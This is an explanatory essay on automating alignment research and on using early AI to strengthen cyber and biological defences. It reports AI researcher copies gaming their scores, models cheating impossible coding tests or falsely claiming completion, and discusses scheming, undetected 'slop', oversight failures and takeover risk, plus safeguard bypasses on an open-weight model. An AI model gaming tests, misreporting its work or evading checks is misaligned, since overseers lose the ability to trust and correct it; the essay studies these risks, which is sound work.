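Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. People chose the problem, built the tests and gave each copy a different, vague starting direction. Without different directions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. They also did worse when people prescribed a fixed series of steps.

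The score of 0.97 overstates how well the method works, because the copies could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so tune their work to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports results on new kinds of problem. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, it found no significant improvement. Wen and colleagues suspect that their setup for that trial was too crude.

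The copies also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single question, resubmit, and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. On coding problems, where the AI was supposed to judge whether a program was right, copies ran the program instead. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but it concluded that people still need to inspect the results and the methods.

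*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten faults that real models have, including deception, flattery and making things up. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model. The methods could not rely on imitating a stronger AI, and the researchers rejected any that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test that the copies had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

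Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human one. Giving the AI a human idea to start from didn't improve its results, but every run already drew on human ideas because it began with a survey of published research.

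The last experiment comes closest to the bootstrapping plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus.

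That is a case of a weaker AI helping to align a stronger one. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the 65% may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved elsewhere. The early version had also already received some training on alignment-related data. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The experiment tested the plan's second step but not the safety assessment.

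In all this work, people decided what to measure. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that designing the measurements is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research, and that it has more in common with conceptual work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) supports him with its findings that people were still pivotal when AI agents created new tests, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that the agents were not good enough at locating where an AI had cheated.

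Ramez Naam's *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (2026) also offers some evidence about which principles AI would try to pass on to its successors. Naam let models edit the documents that set out their guiding principles, and every model he tested added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people more carefully. This is mildly reassuring, although writing a good rule is much easier than training a successor to follow it.

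Together, the experiments count against the strong version of the circularity objection, because they show that AI not proven to be aligned can already do useful alignment research, at least on faults that people know how to measure. They are much weaker evidence that the safety loop can keep up with advances in capability. Chen and colleagues' main experiments used training runs of about 30 minutes, so the AI could try hundreds of ideas. Some dangerous faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and testing a remedy for those would take far longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability.

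### A plan with many conditions

Dickens makes a different criticism, which is that too many things have to go right. He examined the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which uses AI to help align later AI, and listed eight conditions that it depends on:

1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. When stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to handle them.
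3. Google or somebody else can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous abilities if a system has them.
5. Google can align the AI that does the research, or can easily spot misalignment, or doesn't need to align it because people can supervise it well enough.
6. Google spends enough compute on alignment, instead of on something more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
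8. AI weaker than superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

If the eight conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9^8, or about 43%. A plan can therefore be more likely to fail than succeed even though each part will probably work.

But these conditions are not independent. For example, if AI improves slowly and steadily, Google is more likely both to have enough time and to recognise danger when it appears. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the problem is forgiving and a 20% chance that it is unforgiving. Each condition has a 99% chance of holding if the problem is forgiving and a 54% chance if it is not. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold is now 74%.

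Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A company that spends heavily on alignment may lose its lead, and so lose the time it needs. If eight conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold can be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on how they are connected. It is 20% if no two can fail together, because each condition then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of failure.

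A better method is to estimate the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiply. The result still depends on how finely the list divides the conditions. Someone who splits one 90% condition into three and gives each 90% lowers the combined probability to 73% without learning anything new.

A plan is sturdier when its conditions can be met in more than one way, and the fifth condition can be met in three. If each way has a 50% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%. Dickens wants plans to have many more alternatives like this, so that a backup still works if the first method's assumptions are false. But the backups have to be different enough not to fail together, and an AI that is very good at deceiving people could defeat all three at once.

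Other plans need the same scrutiny. A global halt also depends on conditions, such as governments agreeing to it and catching violators. But Dickens thinks Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's proposal for an "off switch" and a halt depends on fewer conditions than the alternatives they considered.

Finally, the 43% is the chance that the plan works as written, and a failed plan doesn't always lead to catastrophe. A developer might find that its research AI is scheming, or that its tests don't work, and stop. If people noticed half of all failures in time and stopped safely, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 43% to about 72%. That would require the developer to be willing to stop and its rivals not to carry on without it.

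## Can safety research done by AI be trusted?

A developer can stop in time only if it notices that its plan has failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about failures that nobody notices. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving wrote it in May 2026 at the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. They set aside two more familiar ways that the plan to align AI one generation at a time could fail. A scheming AI might sabotage the research, or people and AI together might find no way to align the next model. In the second case, they would at least know they had failed and could hold the model back.

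Bowkis and colleagues worry instead about a research AI that has no hidden goal but still produces a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. The developer would then deploy a misaligned model, believing it was safe, and use it to work on the next model.

### Work that people can't judge reliably

Some research tasks, which Leike calls crisp, have a clear test of success. A proof is either valid or not, and the code for an experiment either runs or crashes. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one.

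The trouble comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks "hard to supervise". A developer can average out random mistakes by asking more reviewers. But if most reviewers make the same mistake, adding reviewers won't help, and an AI that learns from their ratings will learn the mistake too.

Alignment research has many of these tasks because nobody can directly measure the properties it studies. A developer wants to know whether a model would do something terrible if it had the power to, and the direct way to find out is to give it that power. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as how honestly the model answers test questions, or whether a technique works on a weaker model deliberately made deceptive. Somebody then has to judge how well the results carry over to the case researchers care about. A model would get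 the same score on a thousand test questions whether it answered honestly because it is honest or because lying would gain it nothing.

At first, people would make most of these judgements while AI ran the experiments. But even routine work involves choices. An AI testing another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to set up and how to interpret the results. Later, AI would also invent the measurements and write the safety assessments, and people would mainly review the results, as a funding body does with its grants. Any flaw in one of those measurements would then carry over into all the research that relied on it.

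### Why trial and error may not help

Scientists have often made progress despite bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They abandoned this idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of correction works well where people can easily test ideas, as in physics, and less well in fields like psychology. In alignment, the test that would expose the worst mistakes is deploying a powerful misaligned AI, and there might be no chance to revise the theory afterwards.

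Charlie Griffin, also of the AI Security Institute, compares this with testing drugs in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Giving a drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but a bad drug may kill the patient. A test in a petri dish is safe but can mislead. Developers who want AI to make money can run useful tests between these extremes. They can have it trade with pretend money, then real money, and then try to raise the value of a whole company. Each step is riskier and more informative than the one before, and even an irresponsible company could probably survive a few failures. Griffin doubts that alignment offers a similar series of steps.

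Irving has since left the institute and is a cofounder of Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he imagined companies whose new superintelligent models each have a 20% chance of a capability failure and a 20% chance of an alignment failure. After a capability failure, the company notices that the model is too weak to be useful and tries again, but after an alignment failure, the model takes over the world. At those rates, a company that builds five models can expect one capability failure, but it has only a 33% chance of getting through all five without a takeover.

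How much this matters depends on how suddenly models change. If each model differs only slightly from the last, a mistaken theory might cause visible trouble while people can still recover. One reader told Griffin that AI progress had so far been rapid but continuous. Irving expects a sharp change when models pass human ability, because people will no longer be able to judge their work reliably. He notes that all the existing evidence comes from before that point, and that repeated attempts haven't solved even some of the problems that are safe to study. For example, companies have tried hard to stop models from cheating at their tasks, but they still release models that cheat.

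### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

People make mistakes in alignment research too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find:

1. Training favours mistakes that reviewers miss. If developers reward AI for work that people approve of, it learns to avoid the errors they notice and keeps the rest. Irving gives an example from the board game Go. An AI that trains for long enough against one weak player learns tricks that beat that player, and then loses badly to a strong one.
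2. AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't. A research AI might store a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A reviewer might not think to look for such an error because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it.
3. AI researchers resemble each other. Copies of one model have the same training and the same weights, so they tend to be wrong about the same things.
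4. There is much more to check. AI can produce research faster than people can review it carefully, and a safety assessment based on a huge number of results has more hidden connections between them.
5. People may be unable to follow the argument. A method for aligning superintelligence might depend on concepts that people don't have, or on rules of thumb that AI has picked up from vast amounts of data.

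Developers could reduce the third problem by having different companies' models check each other, although models trained on much the same data would still share many faults. The fifth problem is harder to reduce.

There is already evidence that models pass off bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports from April 2026 on how two models handled impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because a model given an impossible task can only cheat or admit defeat. But a research AI may well face alignment problems that it can't solve. The testers caught these lies easily because they knew the tasks were impossible, whereas the research AI's supervisors won't know which problems it can't solve. The claim that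 AI's mistakes will become harder to catch is still mostly a prediction.

### When every test has the same flaw

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every piece of research in it is sound. Suppose a developer has three tests for scheming, each of which misses a scheming model 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three miss it only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats all three, perhaps because the model can tell when it is being tested. Each test could still have a 10% miss rate on its own, so measuring them separately wouldn't reveal the problem. All three would then miss a scheming model about 5% of the time, fifty times as often.

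Suppose also that the developer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If m is the chance that all three tests miss a scheming model, then the chance that a model which passed is scheming is

0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8).

This is about 0.025% if the tests are independent and about 1.2% if they have the shared flaw. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would think its model was roughly fifty times safer than it was.

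More tests of the same kind would hardly help. The first test lowers the chance of scheming from 20% to 2.4%, the next two lower it to 1.2%, and a hundred more would leave it there. One additional test with the same 10% miss rate but without the shared flaw would lower it to about 0.13%. Adding a different kind of test is therefore worth much more than adding many similar ones, but many similar tests are what automated research provides most easily.

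The flaw may be in a theory rather than a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new model isn't scheming, that all assume the same theory of how AI behaves. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be worthless. Some connections between papers are easy to see, as when two use the same technique. Others involve a whole group of papers, even though no two seem related. New connections can also appear suddenly. If a model learns to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

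A developer could simplify the calculation by relying on a few key papers, but if AI chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues think this method might help. However, the network can include only the connections somebody has thought of.

### Is checking easier than producing?

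John Wentworth made a related argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* in January 2025. He thinks the most likely route to disaster is "slop", meaning research that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. In his scenario, a company builds early transformative AI, and its alignment team asks it how to align superintelligence and gets a plausible answer. The team can't test the answer without building a superintelligence, and it has experience only with weaker models, so it accepts the answer. The company then builds superintelligence and discovers the mistake too late, or never.

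Wentworth describes several variations. The AI may flatter the team by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. The team may ask the AI to criticise its own proposal and get subtly flawed reassurances, because it is easier to find an argument that satisfies a few people than to solve the problem. Or somebody may correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming, but that doesn't make its answer any better.

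Wentworth goes further than Bowkis and colleagues by treating scheming in early AI as a fairly small part of the danger. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research disagreed, saying that slop would probably be much harder to deal with if the AI were also scheming. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their disagreement but neither had really argued the point. In any case, developers have to guard against both slop and scheming, since fixing one doesn't fix the other.

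A more hopeful view is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku is correct, even if it took hours to solve. If alignment is similar, people could recognise good research that they could never have produced. Carlsmith makes a similar case for optimism about experimental work in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). But some things are harder to check than to produce. A program can be written in a day, and nobody may ever be able to establish that it has no security holes. A safety assessment is more like the program, because it has to rule out every way in which a model might be dangerous.

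Shlegeris suggested checking an AI's answers by asking it to explain its reasoning and putting the same question to it twice in different words. It should have trouble inventing consistent explanations for the same wrong answer. Wentworth replied that this fails when the wrong answer is the natural one. If most experts in a field hold a mistaken belief and training has rewarded the AI for agreeing with them, it will give their answer both times. He said that overcoming this would take more than rephrasing the question, but didn't claim it would be very hard.

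Wentworth expects the same AI to make real breakthroughs in physics or biology and produce slop in alignment, whereas another reader thought such breakthroughs would show that AI could produce more than slop. Training rewards correct answers when people can check them, but when they can't, it can reward answers that play to their biases. If Wentworth is right, an AI's discoveries in other sciences are little reason to trust its alignment research.

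A reader of *Anti-slop interventions* (2025), a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, asked why an AI whose safety ideas sound good but don't work would have better ideas for improving itself. If its ideas for both were equally bad, slop would delay superintelligence as well as alignment. But developers can find out whether a capability idea works by trying it. Irving acknowledges that poor supervision might also slow capability research, but he expects developers to get past it by tinkering. He recalls that versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, seemed superhuman when they played against themselves and then lost badly to a person. Its developers adjusted the program, and it went on to beat people easily.

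Some of Wentworth's critics would ask the first research AI only to help build successors at least as trustworthy as people, which could then take on the harder problem. This would make slop less dangerous at the first step, since people know more about judging AI of roughly human ability. Wentworth answers that each generation must both behave well and get the next one to solve the problem, all the way up to superintelligence, so undetected slop at any stage could make the plan fail.

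### Two ways to train a better researcher

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI to do hard-to-supervise work, since rewarding it for human approval isn't enough. One is to train it on tasks that people can check and rely on generalisation, meaning that the skill carries over to tasks they can't check. For example, researchers who want an AI that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. In the process, it might learn a lot about what makes models honest.

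But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI may learn only to predict the results of flawed tests. Researchers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over to the new task, because they can't judge the AI's work on it. They need either a theory that reliably predicts when skills carry over or a better way to check the work.

Irving has disagreed with Amodei about generalisation since they both worked at OpenAI. Around 2018, Amodei expected that developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up and get more good behaviour. Irving became warier after working on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Sparrow mostly avoided racist statements when it answered factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems when the team also trained it to write poetry. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but he thinks companies rely on this too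 much.

Irving does see some promising signs. Models seem to learn traits in bundles, much as people's political opinions tend to cluster. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to praise dictators. OpenAI has found that good behaviour learned in training can spread in the same way. If researchers understood how these bundles form, they might be able to preserve the good ones as models become superintelligent, but Irving says this is still poorly understood.

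The other approach, a form of scalable oversight, is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person may need to judge only the one step on which their disagreement depends. Some steps will still require a fuzzy judgement, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model reveals about a much larger one. Breaking up the task is useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

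People then have to put the parts back together. This is simple for a logical argument, because one broken step defeats it. But in a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and the parts may share flaws, as the three tests did. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to account for this.

Experiments with people revealed another problem with debate. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to make a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that the same problem could affect any kind of scalable oversight. Current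 models aren't much help in studying it because their accuracy drops sharply after a few rounds of debate.

At Resolution, Irving wants to rely more on mathematics. AI can help with proofs without having to win anyone's approval, because people can check whether a proof is correct. Researchers might describe a superintelligence mathematically and try to prove that a certain kind of debate would reward it for honesty. That would move part of alignment research from fuzzy to crisp. But the proof would apply only to the mathematical description, and researchers would still have to judge how closely real AI resembled it.

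Bowkis and colleagues propose testing these remedies on questions with known answers. Non-experts could use AI to judge work that experts can judge without it, or an AI could attempt research that people completed after its training data ended. They also suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another uses AI to look for them. This would measure how many errors reviewers miss, although planted errors may be easier to find than those that result from training.

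## How could early AI strengthen defences before dangerous capabilities spread?

Early AI could also make the world safer through work that is much easier to check than alignment research. If an AI reports a security hole in a program, a tester can try to exploit it, and can try again after the repair. Defenders can therefore use the AI's findings without trusting its judgement about anything else.

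They have to finish before attackers get an AI that is equally good at finding holes. The leading developer usually has a new capability for some months before anyone else does, and if it shares the AI with defenders, they have that long to prepare. The time they have to spare is

W = L − (F + R + I).

Defenders need to find a weakness, repair it and install the repair everywhere before attackers gain the capability that the first developer already has. If attackers gain it 20 weeks after the first developer and each step takes 4 weeks, defenders finish 8 weeks early. If installing the repair takes 20 weeks instead, they finish 8 weeks late, and attackers can use the weakness in the meantime.

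### Why the lag exists, and why it ends

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute the lag to differences in spending. As developers find ways to get more out of the same compute, any given ability becomes cheaper, so more people can afford to train an AI that has it. The biggest spender can use the same savings to build a more capable AI. It therefore reaches a dangerous capability first and is well beyond it by the time a developer with a moderate budget gets there.

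The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Training GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took at least $4.6 million worth of compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered to match its performance for a tenth of the price (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

Attackers don't have to train a model if they can download one. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone with adequate hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. A capability that only a few companies had is then widely available, and the developer can't take it back. For most attackers, L is the time until the first open-weight model that is good enough.

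In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this lag an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to prepare, instead of trying to stop dangerous capabilities from ever spreading. Governments can track the most advanced AI by watching only the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But an AI able to help a novice hack the power grid keeps getting cheaper, so denying it to everyone would mean watching more people every year. Toner compares this with a world in which making a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

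She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases for a limited time, which raises L. Researchers can also predict a dangerous capability before any AI has it, so defenders can start sooner. For work that doesn't need the new AI, such as replacing old equipment, starting ten weeks sooner helps as much as delaying attackers by ten weeks.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines and secure software, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology alike. He thought this was worth doing even without a particular threat in mind.

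### Twenty weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to use such a buffer in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. It kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

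Early results in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) show that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Nobody had yet dealt with most of the flaws it found.

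| Open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Likely to prove real and serious, judging by those people had checked | about 3,900 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and about 2% of the serious flaws it expected to be real. The share was likely to be low at that early stage, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic probably missed some fixes that nobody announced. But many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

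The head start ended with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai put off publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. It then published them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In a test on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

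From early April to the end of August is about 20 weeks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a longer lag because it counts back from mid-October. It compares GLM-5.3 with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The best closed models had been about as good six to seven months earlier, in March or April. But by mid-October attackers had already had GLM-5.3 for about seven weeks, so defenders could not use those weeks to prepare before its release.

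Twenty weeks may be slightly too short, since GLM-5.3 is not quite as good as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's scale and Mythos Preview scores 165 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Did defenders use the time?

Twenty weeks was long enough to deal with a single flaw. Suppose Mythos Preview found the flaw within the first 4 weeks. Serious flaws took 2 weeks to repair on average, and by convention users get about 45 days to install a repair before the details become public. That adds up to about 12.5 weeks, leaving 7.5 to spare.

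The time before GLM-5.3 came out wasn't long enough to deal with all 3,900 flaws, because people can check and repair only so many at once. Even if Anthropic sent all 530 reports in the six and a half weeks after the launch, it was sending only about 80 a week. At that pace, reporting all the flaws would take about 48 weeks, and users of the last programs on the list wouldn't be protected until more than eight months after GLM-5.3 came out.

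The pace of repairs probably rose after May. Anthropic expected many more soon, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed flaws by early July. Businesses with paid staff to fix their own code were much faster than volunteers, repairing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7.

The best-resourced companies therefore got a lot of protection from the window, but much of the shared software that everyone depends on got little. Finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, so paying more people to check and repair them would probably have done more good than a better model.

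In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thought in June, about two months too early, that there was no longer a window for strengthening defences before dangerous capabilities spread. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking at the time. The model performed like closed models from the previous November and February, before the large jump that came with Mythos Preview.

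### The last stage is the hardest to shorten

A security fix protects nobody until people install it, and publishing it alerts attackers to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks from these fixes for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

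Suppose attackers begin to exploit a flaw five days after its fix comes out. A website owner who takes a week to install the fix is then exposed for two days.

For a flaw like this, the 20-week lag doesn't matter, because attackers already have a good enough model. Defenders have only the time between the publication of a fix and the first attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to install fixes within hours, not days. That is easy for a browser that updates itself, but much harder for a hospital that has to test every update on machines it can't switch off.

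### The next window

Attackers are already on course to get a more advanced capability. On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes its test of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model never did. A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only that April.

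Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test favoured the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

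The NCSC expects open-weight models with comparable skills during 2027, assuming they lag by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was already in Epoch's rankings on 23 October 2026, so a four-month lag would end by late February 2027 and a six-month lag by late April. If maintainers kept to their May 2026 pace, they would then still be working through the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

Estimates of the lag differ, partly because researchers measure different things:

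- AISI measured 6 to 10 months for the hacking skills of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for those it tested in mid-2026.
- CAISI, a US government testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills resembled those of a model released four months earlier. Its overall ability resembled that of a model two months older still.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind in general ability on 3 December 2026.

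Under all of these estimates, defenders would have less than a year. If AI progress speeds up, the next capability may also arrive before people have prepared for the previous one. Toner is pessimistic about a world that must deal with several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a possible loss of control over AI, all within a few years.

### Protecting people against disease

Biological threats are harder to defend against than cyber threats because protection takes longer to make and distribute. A software company can write one fix and send it to a billion devices, but a vaccine maker has to produce every dose and somebody has to inject it. Britain began its Covid vaccinations in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. If attackers had a new capability after five months and a vaccine took eleven, the first dose would come six months too late.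 Protecting everybody at high risk would then take months more, as it did in England, which went into lockdown in January even though vaccinations had begun.

Useful defences against an engineered disease are therefore mostly ones that people can prepare without knowing which disease is coming. Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert in the field, suggests several:

- companies that make DNA to order could check what customers are asking for;
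- researchers could develop antivirals and vaccines that work against many diseases, such as a universal flu vaccine;
- governments could build factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine or treatment;
- they could stockpile protective equipment, such as masks;
- they could also expand the monitoring that detects an outbreak early.

With a stockpile of masks, F and R are both zero by the time an outbreak begins, and only distribution remains.

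Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful act harder to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when one does succeed. Checking DNA orders is avoidance, because someone with good advice from an AI still needs the materials. Masks are a defence, and treatments and recovery plans are a remedy.

Remedies matter in cybersecurity too. In December 2026, the British prime minister disclosed that attackers had used AI in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Some of the department's services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Good backups and rehearsed repair plans would shorten such an outage whatever the attackers' method.

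The time to prepare defences against biological attacks may already have run out. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer had begun. That August, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the most advanced AI within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). If the same is true of biology, attackers could have had a small model capable of giving this help by late 2026. That date is a guess based on general ability, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. But the safeguards on open-weight models are not very reassuring. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it tested.

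### Does better AI help attackers more?

An attacker may need only one weakness, while a defender has to deal with all of them. If a company has 20 serious flaws and a 95% chance of repairing each in time, its chance of repairing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. On this view, giving both sides a better AI helps the attacker more.

Defenders have some advantages of their own. They can search their code for flaws before they release it, and a flaw they remove is gone for every attacker. Anthropic expects software to become far more secure in the long run for this reason, although it sees new risks while AI finds flaws faster than people repair them. Defenders can also build several barriers, so that one flaw isn't enough for an attack to succeed.

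AISI's December result suggests that defenders shouldn't rely on barriers alone, since the models got past strong ones when nobody was there to respond. The long-run hope also depends on people fixing old flaws faster than they write new ones. That hope doesn't carry over easily to biology, because nobody can redesign the human body to remove its weaknesses. The balance between attack and defence therefore has to be judged separately for each field, and success in software would be little evidence of success against engineered diseases.

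Another worry is that defensive tools can also be used to attack. An AI that finds security holes for a system's owners can also find them for attackers, and knowledge of viruses that helps scientists develop a vaccine may help somebody make a weapon. Restricting access partly addresses this by giving defenders the tool first. The leading developer will also usually have a newer model by the time attackers get the old one, so defenders can use the better of the two. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but only as part of a wider effort. Much of that effort involves no AI, including measures such as masks, backups and a second step at login, which give attackers nothing they can use.

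But restricting access also excludes some defenders. Anthropic decided which organisations would get several months of protection before everybody else, and a small hospital was less likely to be chosen than a large software company. If developers restrict access for longer, they may gain time but protect less, because fewer defenders can use the tool. Project Glasswing's expansion from about 50 organisations to about 200 reduced that problem but also gave thieves more places to steal access from.

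### Defence against AI itself

Toner accepts that a world well protected against human criminals could still be defenceless against a misaligned superintelligence. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case.

Defenders benefit from a lag because they have the most capable AI before the attacker does. If the attacker is itself the most capable AI, the lag L in the formula is zero, and any protection that takes time to find and install comes too late. Defenders would also have to seek help from the attacker or from a weaker AI.

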